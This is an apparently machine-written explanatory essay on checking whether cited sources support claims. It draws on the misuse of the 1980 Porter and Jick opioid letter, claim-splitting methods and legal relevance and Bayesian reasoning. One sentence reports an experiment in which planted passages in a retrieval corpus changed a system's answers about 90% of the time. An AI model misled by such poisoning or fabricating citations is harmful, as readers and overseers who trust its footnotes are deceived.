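# Teaching AI systems to judge whether cited evidence supports a claim

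## What a citation promises and the ways it can fail

A citation accompanies a statement and refers the reader to a document they can look up. Scholars, lawyers and journalists have long used citations to support what they write, and AI systems now produce many of them when answering questions or compiling reports. A cited document can be real, readable and on the right subject, yet still give the reader no reason to believe the sentence that cites it. Telling good citations from useless ones is an old problem in scholarship and law, and it is now an engineering problem too.

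A reader who sees a citation assumes that the document exists, that it has the content attributed to it, and that this content justifies the sentence. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), a study of invented references in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, counts the first two as a citation's evidentiary function. It adds that citations also credit earlier authors and let readers trace findings. The third assumption is easier to overlook because the reader usually supplies the justification. *The academic practice of citation* (Wong, 2016) proposes that the wording around a citation can also reflect how strong a claim the writer is making, so that "has shown" commits the writer to more than "has suggested".

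A claim is a single true-or-false statement for which a writer cites a source. The source passage is the part of the document that should back the claim, and it supports the claim if it justifies the claim as worded, which it may do fully, partly or not at all. Support differs from truth, because a passage can fully support a claim that turns out to be false, and a true claim can cite a passage that doesn't support it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, separates whether a claim is true from whether the cited evidence entails it.

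AI systems handle citations in three roles. A research agent decides what to look up, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. A debater argues against an opponent for one answer to a question and cites sources as evidence. A model judge is a language model that assesses another model's output, for instance by checking whether a report's footnotes support its claims. The overseer is the person who relies on, rates or approves what these systems produce. An overseer who doesn't have time to open every source has to take the citations on trust.

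### A five-sentence letter

On January 10, 1980, The New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter titled *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program. Porter and Jick had examined their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, only one of them major. They concluded that addiction rarely develops in medical patients with no such history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

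Four in 11,882 is about one in 3,000, but that rate needs some care because the letter does not report how many of the 11,882 patients had no history of addiction. It also omits doses, lengths of treatment, any follow-up period, and how addiction was detected. A patient who received a single dose counts the same as one who took the drugs for weeks. Later writers cited the letter as proof that long-term opioid treatment seldom causes addiction, though it provides only some evidence about hospital patients and almost none about people who take opioids at home for years for a bad back.

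In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, published in the same journal, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to March 30, 2017. Citations rose considerably after OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, came on the market in 1995. Eleven other letters published in the journal at about the same time as the 1980 letter had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently assessed how each citing article portrayed the letter. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) cited it as evidence that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

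Neither figure is quite a count of bad citations. An article could be among the 439 and still describe the letter correctly, including the hospital setting, and an article could leave out the hospital while criticizing the letter. But 439 and 491 add up to 930, and there were only 608 articles, so at least 322 of them, more than half, used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning the hospital setting, which limits what the letter can show. Some went further. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* quotes one that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", although the letter itself records four cases.

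Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis. Citation counts cannot establish that, but company records show how the industry used the letter. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence*, searched documents disclosed through litigation and found 15 scientific articles, including Porter and Jick's, cited across 3,666 documents in support of five inaccurate claims about opioids. Purdue, which made OxyContin, gave its sales force a template letter for answering doctors' worries about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had been on opioids. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration for another opioid, Roxicodone, listed Porter and Jick's letter among its references but never discussed it. This is a clear case of citation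 padding, which means adding citations that make a text look better supported than it is.

### Six failures, from the easiest to see to the hardest

Suppose that a report contains the claim "long-term opioid treatment seldom causes addiction" and cites one source for it. The citation can fail in six ways:

1. The source does not exist. The report cites a ten-year follow-up of Porter and Jick's patients that nobody ever carried out.
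2. The source is off topic. The footnote leads to a paper on the repair of wrist fractures.
3. The source is on topic but contains nothing on the claim. It is a trial of how well opioids relieve chronic pain, and the researchers collected no data on addiction.
4. The source supports only something narrower or weaker. It is Porter and Jick's letter.
5. The source states the claim but is a poor authority for it. It is a manufacturer's leaflet that asserts the low risk and gives no data.
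6. The source is accurate, but the writer selected it against contrary evidence. It is a careful study that found little addiction, and the writer left out three equally careful ones that found a good deal.

These failures are listed in order of how much a checker has to read to detect them. A checker can identify an invented source with a catalogue search and can usually spot an irrelevant one from its title. Establishing that a document contains nothing on a claim requires reading the whole document. To catch an overstatement, the checker has to compare the patients, length of treatment and degree of certainty in the passage with those in the claim. Recognizing a poor authority requires asking where the source got its information. Reading the cited document can't reveal what the writer chose not to cite.

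Invented references are older than AI, but language models produce them in their own way. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, attributes most human citation errors to carelessness, whereas a language model combines author names, venues and technical terms that are probable for the field. Because references follow a rigid format, the result looks like any other reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, even though such references are easy to detect when someone checks.

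Some fabricated citations are only partly invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes Ansari's hand-coding of 100 fabricated citations, of which 66 were complete fabrications, 27 were partly corrupted versions of real references, and four were cases of "identifier hijacking", in which a real identifier is attached to the wrong work. The link in a hijacked reference opens a different paper, so a check that tests only whether links work will pass it.

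Human authors also cite documents that have no bearing on their sentence. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) repeats an example from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues. A medical article stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. This kind of error is harder to spot when the source supports the other details in the sentence. *The opioid epidemic* (2017), a review article on opioids and the blood-brain barrier, correctly gives Porter and Jick's figures of 4 addictions in 11,882 patients, but says the addictions occurred "after leaving the hospital". Porter and Jick's letter has no information about patients after discharge.

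A few words are often enough to overstate a source, even when writers are trying to correct the record. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* acknowledges the limitations of Porter and Jick's letter, but states that 439 authors had cited it as proof that addiction was rare in long-term opioid therapy. Leung and colleagues had used that number for a less specific claim, that the letter was cited as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. Their conclusion mentions long-term therapy, but without a number. The error is small and does not harm the article's argument, but it shows how easily "evidence" becomes "proof" and a qualification moves from one sentence to another. Research agents can also overstate by merging several papers into one confident claim that none of them makes. Ding and colleagues consider this the most important failure when an AI system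 writes a literature survey.

When a citation's fault is poor authority, the cited passage agrees with the claim, so comparing the two reveals no problem. Another clear example from the opioid literature is "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted to prescribed opioids may be in untreated pain and need more of them. The idea comes from a 1989 report on a single patient. In 2014 a clinicians' network for the care of homeless people recommended that doctors rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder, and Gupta and colleagues found that it cited the 1989 report. By then the idea had appeared in 224 articles, according to *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015). Only 18 contributed to it or questioned it, on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, and none tested it empirically.

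Someone can deliberately cause the same failure in AI systems that look up documents before answering. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a handful of crafted passages in a document collection and changed the system's answers about 90% of the time. A system misled this way can cite a real passage that states exactly what the system claims. A citation can also fail in more than one way at once. Porter and Jick's letter is too narrow to support the claim about long-term treatment, and because it is only five sentences long, with no methods or supporting data, it would be weak evidence even for a claim about hospitals.

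Authors can cite selectively without bad faith. Baethge and Jergas point out that authors may favor sources that are accessible, familiar, or published in a prestigious journal, and that each citation may still be accurate. A debater has a stronger motive to cite selectively because it argues for one side.

### How often human authors get it wrong

F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the journal that printed Porter and Jick's letter, warned readers of medical articles that the cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". Mogull (2017) opens *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, a review of the research that followed, with this warning. Researchers in this field sample published articles, look up the sources and judge whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. They call a mismatch a quotation error, whether or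 not the author used quotation marks.

In the most recent meta-analysis, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the citing article seriously misrepresents the source or the source does not support the claim at all, occur in 8.0% of all quotations. Minor errors occur in 7.8%. De Lacey and colleagues give the example of an article that referred to "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source, and these make up 5.3%.

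The 16.9% figure is an average across widely varying results, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that another similar study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), their earlier meta-analysis, found 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones. The new estimate is lower because of a change in method, not because quotation accuracy improved. Many studies had counted references, each of which an article may cite several times, and Baethge and Jergas now correct for this. When they applied the correction to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%. They found no trend across four decades. Articles in more prestigious journals did slightly better, but the association is too weak for a reader to rely on.

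Careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, and they seem to disagree most often over minor errors. In the seven studies that reported how well their raters agreed, the average kappa was 0.73, which is good by the usual standards. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement.

These rates cover only some of the listed failures: sources that are off topic, contain nothing on the claim or support something less. Secondary quotations bear on authority, but the studies did not check whether the cited research was sound, and Baethge and Jergas expressly excluded selective citation. The full share of citations that fail in some way is therefore probably higher than one in six. Baethge's 2020 study of psychiatric articles found that 21% of the wrong quotations were of high importance for the article's message and 74% of intermediate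 importance. But Baethge and Jergas concede that there is little firm evidence on the consequences of such errors, and that a claim may be true even though its citation is wrong.

They attribute many of the errors to haste, misreading, or revisions that leave a reference next to the wrong sentence. They also suspect that their estimate may be one of the last to be largely unaffected by AI. They think AI could help find such errors, but systems that depend on the written record may repeat the misquotations already in it.

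## Stating the claim and what the citation is offered to show

The committee that drafted the US Federal Rules of Evidence said that evidence is relevant only in relation to a matter that someone wants to prove. The law professor George James had argued in 1941 that to find out whether an item is relevant, one must first find out which proposition it is supposed to be relevant to. A checker who compares Porter and Jick's letter with a topic, such as "opioids and addiction", will always find a match, but often won't find one when comparing it with an exact claim. Writers rarely set out their claims one by one, so the checker has to extract them first.

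### Splitting a sentence

Suppose that a research agent writes the following sentence and gives it a single footnote, to Porter and Jick:

> Porter and Jick reported in 1980 that four of 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics became addicted, so addiction may be rarer than doctors had feared, even in people who take these drugs for years.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a procedure for such sentences, which they built into a system called Claimify. A language model first removes anything that no evidence could verify, such as an opinion. It then looks for words or constructions with more than one possible meaning and settles them from the surrounding text, if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer. Here "it" is addiction and "them" is narcotics. Only then does the model split the sentence,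 and it puts in square brackets whatever it inferred from context. The opioid sentence yields four claims:

1. Porter and Jick reported in 1980 that four of 11,882 hospital patients who received narcotics became addicted.
2. Addiction [to narcotics] may be rarer [among hospital patients who receive them] than doctors had feared.
3. Addiction [to narcotics] may be rarer than doctors had feared among people who take [narcotics] for years.
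4. Porter and Jick's count is a reason to believe claims 2 and 3.

The fourth claim is easy to miss because it consists of the word "so". Separating the claims shows how little the footnote covers. The letter supports the first claim almost as worded. It has no information on what doctors had feared, so the comparison in the second claim needs another source. It also has no information on people who take narcotics for years.

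"Almost" is there because the sentence omits that the four addicted patients had no history of addiction. A checker who reads this condition in the letter and adds it to the claim has corrected the claim instead of checking it. Missing context should come from the writer's own text. A short summary can keep such conditions. *Looking Back, Moving Forward in Pain Medicine*, a review article, includes the hospital setting, "at least one opioid" and the absence of earlier addiction in one sentence. Purdue included none of these conditions when it claimed in the 1990s that fewer than 1% of pain patients became addicted. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, that claim rested on Porter and Jick's letter and a study that found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. "Pain patients" is a much wider group than the patients in either source.

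Hedges need the same care as populations, because a source that raises a possibility can support "may be rarer" without supporting "is rarer".

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a way to store a claim without losing its conditions. Its example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a checker reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it drops the date and the exclusion. If it keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false. *TriQua* records a core claim (France, has a population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so the checker can assess everything together but mark only the part that is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two rival methods. The more useful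 result is that a writer learns which part to fix. For the third opioid claim, the core would be that addiction is rarer than doctors had feared, with "among people who take narcotics for years" and "may" attached as qualifiers.

### How splitting goes wrong

Much of this work responds to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at cases where a checker judged a text correctly as a whole but incorrectly after it was split. They found four kinds of error: lost context, including logical links like the "so" above; vague references; needless fragments; and changes of meaning. FActScore tended to produce needless fragments, while VeriScore, a later method that extracts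 only verifiable claims, tended to lose context.

The effect of splitting claims depended on the checking model. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised a weak model's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger model's from 80.0% to 71.1%. The stronger model could already handle the full claims, so simplifying them helped little, and the errors introduced by splitting reduced its accuracy.

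A subtler problem arises when sources support every part of a claim but not the whole. One source might establish that many people take opioids for years for back pain, and another that addiction was rare in a group of hospital patients. Together they cover every element of "addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years for back pain", but they don't support that claim. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call this patchwork aggregation. They also found that when a small language model, Gemma2-9B, checked short claims by filling in who, what, when, where, why and how separately, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model looked at the evidence again with the full claim in view. So a checker should compare the evidence with the original sentence after judging the parts.

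Each part of a claim also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and human annotators marked the passages relevant to each. Splitting improved the verdicts when each smaller claim came with its own passages. When the researchers repeated the same block of evidence after every claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. For a citation checker, this means recording a passage for each claim rather than one document for the whole sentence.

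Long sentences should still be split. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a system treated a statement with several parts as one unit and marked it as supported on partial evidence. The opioid sentence would pass such a check because its first clause is supported.

Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting claims has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, but one could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists". Such trivial claims can distort scores based on counting claims. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score over 80% on measures like FActScore with hardly any real content. Ten repetitions of "Biden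 is a human" would earn a perfect score. *CORE* therefore counts only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. Restoring a claim's context can also create repetition, because it brings in information from neighboring claims (*DnDScore*, 2024). A sensible rule is to split a claim only if its parts could receive different verdicts and the difference would matter to the reader.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim keeps enough context by writing a second version with all its context restored, searching for evidence on both versions and comparing the verdicts. In one of their examples, a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then support it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict would be right, but the cited page would be about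 the wrong person. Even with Claimify, which did best on this test, adding the missing context reversed the verdict for about 12% of claims. For another 7% or 8%, the verdict stayed the same, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

Most splits are better than these examples suggest. *VetScore* (2026), a study of fact-checking for long veterinary answers, manually reviewed 120 text segments and found problems in 11. Most were minor, but five were slight changes of meaning, which matter more to a citation check than to an average score. The requirements in *CREDENCE* (2026) are a reasonable final test: each claim makes one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the original sentence, every person or thing in that sentence appears in at least one claim, and no two claims are nearly identical. A citation checker should also confirm that the claims keep each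 number, date, comparison and hedge.

### Which citation covers which claim

Writers don't repeat a footnote after every sentence, so many claims have a source but no marker. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for reports by research agents, deal with this by sorting claims into six types:

- A: the sentence has its own citation.
- B: the source appears elsewhere in the same section.
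- C: the source appears in an earlier section.
- D: the claim only recaps the report's own content or structure.
- E: the claim needs no citation, for instance because it is common knowledge.
- F: the claim needs a source and the report has none for it.

For types B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on for its meaning, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors, and a later paragraph adds that the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. Both claims inherit the first citation. Another claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, depends on no earlier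 sentence and is type F.

In the reports Han and colleagues evaluated, 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had a citation marker. Back-tracking raised the share that a checker could test to about 91%. Collecting every citation near the claim instead recovered up to 93% of the right citations in a test on 131 claims, but it also included many irrelevant ones, and back-tracking was more precise. Sorting the claims was harder. GPT-5-mini, the model they chose for this, scored about 68 out of 100 on the six types and 79 on the simpler question of whether a claim belongs to types A to C.

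An inherited citation may not support the claim that inherits it, so the checker still has to read the source. In the solar example, the source reports 46.2% efficiency "under concentrated light". That supports the sentence about laboratories, but the source may well contain nothing about land, and the report has dropped the condition about the light by the time it discusses solar farms. Likewise, if the opioid sentence were followed by "Doctors can therefore prescribe them with confidence", that claim would inherit the citation to Porter and Jick's letter, which would not support it.

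### What the citation is for

Courts require evidence to concern something that matters to the case. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 401* defines relevant evidence as evidence that makes more or less probable "any fact that is of consequence to the determination of the action". According to the official comment, those words contain the concept of materiality. Evidence can prove a fact beyond doubt and still be immaterial if that fact has no bearing on how the case is decided.

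Whether a claim is material depends on the question the report answers. For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for chronic back pain, the third opioid claim is material and the year of the letter is not. For a historian of the opioid crisis, the year matters too. A report can cite its names, dates and counts faultlessly but have no sound citation for the claim its advice depends on, and most of its footnotes will still pass. A checker should therefore write down the report's question and mark as decisive the citations its conclusion depends on.

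One document can also serve different purposes. Leung and colleagues also cite Porter and Jick's letter, but as the text that later authors misused, and no source could be better for that purpose.

American lawyers have a vocabulary for purpose. The Bluebook, a widely used guide to legal citation, lists short signals that a writer puts before a citation to indicate how the source relates to the sentence. Miller (2026), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a handout from Georgetown Law, sets out what each one means. The examples here apply them to opioids:

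| Signal | Relation of source to claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | The source directly states the claim. | "Porter and Jick found four cases of addiction among patients with no history of it", citing the letter |
| *See* | The source clearly supports the claim, but the reader must take a small step. | "Most of the patients in their files had received no narcotic", citing the letter, which gives 11,882 out of 39,946 |
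| *Cf.* | The source supports a different claim that is similar enough to help. | "Addiction is rare in people who take opioids for years", citing the letter |
| *See generally* | The source is background. | "Attitudes to opioids changed in the 1990s", citing a history of pain medicine |
| *But see* | The source clearly but indirectly supports a contrary claim. | "Readers knew that the letter concerned hospital patients", citing Leung and colleagues |

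The signal *contra* introduces a source that directly states the opposite of the claim, as the Tarlton Law Library at the University of Texas explains.

*Cf.* and *see generally* also call for an explanatory parenthesis, a few words on what the source contains. In Miller's example of *cf.*, the claim is that a prisoner's broken leg is a serious medical need, and the cited case is followed by "(holding that a broken arm qualifies as a serious medical need)". The reader can see that the injuries differ and decide whether the case still supports the claim. For the letter, the parenthesis might read "(finding four cases among hospital patients with no history of addiction)". That would have shown readers the hospital setting, which most citing articles left out. It is doubtful that the letter deserves even a *cf.* for a claim about long-term use, since Miller requires the analogy to be compelling.

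A research agent could label its citations in the same way. For each one, it would record the claim with its qualifiers, the exact passage, a label and, unless the passage states the claim outright, a note in parentheses. The labels could be plain words: "states", "implies", "similar case", "background" and "against". A model judge could then check whether each label is accurate, whereas a judge limited to "supported" and "unsupported" would count a correctly labelled "similar case" as a failure. An overseer with ten minutes could go straight to the decisive claims and see which of them rest on anything weaker than "states". LawProse's *Sweat the Signals* reserves *see generally* for background and not for the legal rule itself. Similarly, a decisive claim with only background citations has no support. The "against" label also gives the agent a regular place to put contrary evidence, though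 the agent can still leave it empty.

The labels take up space. The Alabama Lawyer's *Mixed Signals* warns that signals and their parentheses make briefs long and paragraphs unwieldy, but adds that a brief full of weak signals probably has too many citations anyway. Many legal writers also use *see* inaccurately, according to Smith (2015) in *I Can See Clearly Now*. The Bluebook's rule on *see* changed in its sixteenth edition and later changed back, and a guide from the State Bar of Arizona suggests that lawyers who put *see* before every citation may never have noticed the second change. AI systems add another problem, because the agent that chose the source also chooses the label. If it labels a loose analogy "states", the reader is worse off than with a bare footnote, because the label discourages them from opening the source. The quoted passage is the best protection, since a reader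 can compare it with the claim in a few seconds.

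## Testing whether the source bears on the claim

Once a checker has the exact claim and the passage cited for it, it can check whether the passage bears on the claim. American federal courts decide the same question under *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Besides requiring that the fact matter to the case, the rule requires only that the evidence have "any tendency" to raise or lower the probability of that fact. The same test applies directly to citations, so a source is relevant to a claim if it makes the claim more or less probable.

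The word "any" makes the test easy to pass, as the drafting committee intended. The committee called any stricter test unworkable and unrealistic, and quoted a line from a treatise on evidence: "A brick is not a wall." Lawyers build a case from many pieces of evidence, and none has to prove it alone. If a man on trial for a shooting bought a revolver shortly beforehand, the purchase is relevant, even though most people who buy revolvers don't shoot anyone. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a defendant's favorite color as an example of an irrelevant fact. No statute settles which facts are relevant, and the legal scholar James Thayer held in 1898 that judges must rely on logic and general experience. Similarly, a citation checker can't establish relevance just by comparing the words of a passage with the words of a claim. It also needs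 knowledge of the world, such as how taking opioids in hospital differs from taking them at home.

A source can pass such an easy test and still have little probative value, which is how much it changes the probability of the claim. Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together meets the standard that the decision requires, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore wanted courts to demand more than minimal probative value before they called evidence relevant, because juries might exaggerate weak evidence. His opponents answered that whether evidence bears on a fact is a separate question from whether it is worth the jury's time. A citation checker should also separate these questions, because a writer can keep a weak source and either add a better one or tone down the claim, but should remove an irrelevant source.

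### How far a source moves the probability

Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, gave the rule a mathematical form. He used Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and wrote it in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is the same as odds of 1:1, and 80% is the same as odds of 4:1. In words and then in symbols, the formula is:

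> new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds
>
> O(H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × O(H)

H is the claim and E is the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not-H) is its probability if the claim is false. The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

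In Lempert's first example, a juror thinks a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The juror then learns that the criminal left type A blood at the scene, and that the defendant has type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. If the defendant is guilty, the blood at the scene was certain to be type A. If someone else did it, the probability was 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or from 50% to 67%. In another example, the defendant supports the liberal candidate in a conservative town where only one voter in ten does. With no reason to think that liberals are more prone to the crime, the probability that the defendant supports the liberal is 0.1 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The ratio is 1, so the evidence is irrelevant, even though it might well anger a conservative jury.

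The same calculation works when a writer cites Porter and Jick's letter for the claim "addiction is rare in outpatients who take opioids for years". Nobody has measured the two probabilities, so the values here are made up to illustrate the method. If the claim is true, a search of hospital files would very probably find few cases of addiction, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If the claim is false, and many outpatients become addicted over the years, the search would still probably find few cases, with a probability of, say, 0.90, because hospital files would not show addiction that develops later at home. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

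Suppose researchers follow several thousand outpatients for five years, check them regularly for addiction and find very little. If the claim is true, this result is likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. If the claim is false, a careful study would seldom produce this result, so the probability might be 0.1, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 8.

| Source | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 50% | Reader who starts at 10% |
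|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick's letter | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1.06 | about 51% | about 10.5% |
| Outpatient follow-up study | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | about 89% | about 47% |

The letter is relevant but gives the claim almost no support. If the claim were true, the letter would have a probability of 0.95 and the follow-up study 0.8, so a model judge that asks only whether a passage is what one would expect if the claim were true will rank the letter above the study. The study gives more support because it would be less probable than the letter if the claim were false. Sufficiency is a separate matter because, as the last column of the table shows, a reader who doubts the claim at first should still think it slightly more likely false than true after reading a good study that supports it.

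Lempert allows courts to treat evidence as irrelevant when its ratio is very close to 1. A ratio of 1.5 is not close enough, because it raises the odds by half, but the letter's 1.06 could reasonably qualify. He also points out that several weak pieces of evidence can be considerable when combined. With the invented values, matching the follow-up study would take 39 independent sources as weak as the letter, and hundreds of articles that all cite the same letter do not count as independent.

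People also misjudge the probabilities that make up the ratio. Lempert imagines an assault trial in which the defendant is a heroin addict. One in 500 assailants is an addict, compared with one in 1,000 other people, so the evidence should double the odds of guilt. Jurors who believe that only one in 10,000 other people is an addict will multiply the odds by twenty instead. Readers of articles that cited Porter and Jick without mentioning that the patients were in hospital may have made a similar mistake. A doctor who assumed that the researchers had followed patients at home for years might have put the second probability at 0.10 instead of 0.90. The ratio would then be 9.5, making the letter look like excellent evidence.

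Another mistake is to read 0.95 as the probability that the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this the prosecutor's fallacy. An expert testifies that blood from a crime scene has a 5% chance of matching a person who did not leave it. The defendant matches, and the jury concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to have left the blood. If the other evidence had put that probability at 1%, the match would raise it to about 17%.

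### When a source depends on another fact

To get from the letter to the claim about outpatients, a reader has to infer from the files that few of these patients became addicted, then that the same is true of hospital patients in general, and then that it is true of people who take opioids at home for years. A source can be relevant because it strengthens or weakens just one of these steps, since Rule 401 covers intermediate facts as well as final ones. For example, a table showing how long Porter and Jick's patients took narcotics would bear on the last step, because the longer they took the drugs, the more they resembled long-term users. A search by topic could easily miss that table, since it might not contain the word "addiction".

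Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. The drafting committee's example is a spoken warning, which can't show that a person knew of a danger unless the person heard it. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to the case of Guy Rufus Huddleston, who had sold blank videocassettes from a stolen shipment for less than they cost to make. The only material issue was whether he knew they were stolen. A record store owner testified that Huddleston had also offered new televisions at $28 apiece, and Huddleston said the tapes and the televisions came from the same supplier. On the prosecution's theory, the televisions mattered only if they were stolen too, because repeated deals in stolen goods would suggest that he knew the tapes were stolen.

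The Court held unanimously that the trial judge did not have to conclude that the televisions were stolen before letting the jury hear about them. It was enough that a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that they were stolen. A jury could find that here because of the low price, the large quantity, the lack of a bill of sale, and the other stolen goods from the same supplier.

A citation often supports a claim only if some further fact is true. For example, a survey of medical records that finds few diagnoses of addiction supports a claim about how common addiction was among patients only if their doctors recorded the addictions they saw. A writer who cites the survey should also cite evidence that they did, or state that this is an assumption.

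Some scholars think that conditional relevance rests on a confusion. According to Friedman, in *Conditional probative value*, the law professor Vaughn Ball led the attack and called the concept a "myth". Nance (1990), in *Conditional Relevance Reinterpreted*, explains the objection with the committee's own example. Even if the person probably didn't hear the warning, they might have, so the warning is some evidence that they knew. Suppose that a hundred people gave separate warnings and that the person had only a 5% chance of hearing each one. The person is unlikely to have heard any particular warning, but more than 99% likely to have heard at least one. Requiring proof that the person heard a given warning would exclude all this evidence. Nance adds that anyone with enough imagination can find such a condition for any piece of evidence. Peter Tillers likewise said that all evidence is only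 conditionally relevant, in an email exchange among ten evidence scholars that Park, Tillers and colleagues (2010) published as *Bayes Wars Redivivus*.

On this view, a gun found in a defendant's possession is relevant as long as it could be the murder weapon. *Some Observations on Professor Schwartz's "Foundation" Theory of Evidence* (2019) reports the doubters' conclusion that further proof affects whether the court should admit the gun, not whether it is relevant.

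In *Conditional Relevance and Conditional Admissibility*, Kotzen (2023) replies with a case in which forensic evidence shows that the killer was right-handed, but nobody in court knows which hand the defendant uses. Suppose that 90% of people are right-handed. The probability of the forensic finding is then 0.9 whether the killer is the defendant or someone else. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the finding is irrelevant on its own, even though the defendant probably is right-handed. If a witness then testifies convincingly that the defendant is right-handed, the ratio rises to 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If the defendant turns out to be left-handed, it falls to 0.

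Ball knew of such cases but dismissed them, reasoning that two opposite effects cancel out. Ronald Allen, who extended Ball's argument, replies to Kotzen in *Kotzen, Conditional Relevancy, and the Difficulties of Cross-Disciplinary Dialogue* that the doctrine would matter only if some element of a case had a probability of zero, and that the judge would then end the case anyway. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Kotzen's example, because the chance that the defendant is right-handed is far from zero.

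Some sources support a claim only when combined with another source. Suppose a report claims that a clinic's patients face a lower than average risk of addiction, and cites a trial in which drug A proved less addictive than drug B. If nobody knows which drug the clinic prescribes, the trial may give no support, because the two possibilities can cancel out. The trial supports the claim if a second source shows that the clinic uses drug A, and counts against it if the clinic uses drug B. A checker that looks at each citation separately will miss this, so it should also check whether pairs of sources support the claim together.

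Kotzen argues that the rule is too strict in requiring the condition to be more likely true than not, since a source may have value even when its condition is somewhat unlikely. Nance sees practical sense in the old doctrine because it pushes parties to bring the best evidence they can reasonably get. A research agent should do the same. If the value of a source depends on which drug a clinic prescribes, and the clinic publishes that information, the agent should look it up.

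### What the ratio depends on

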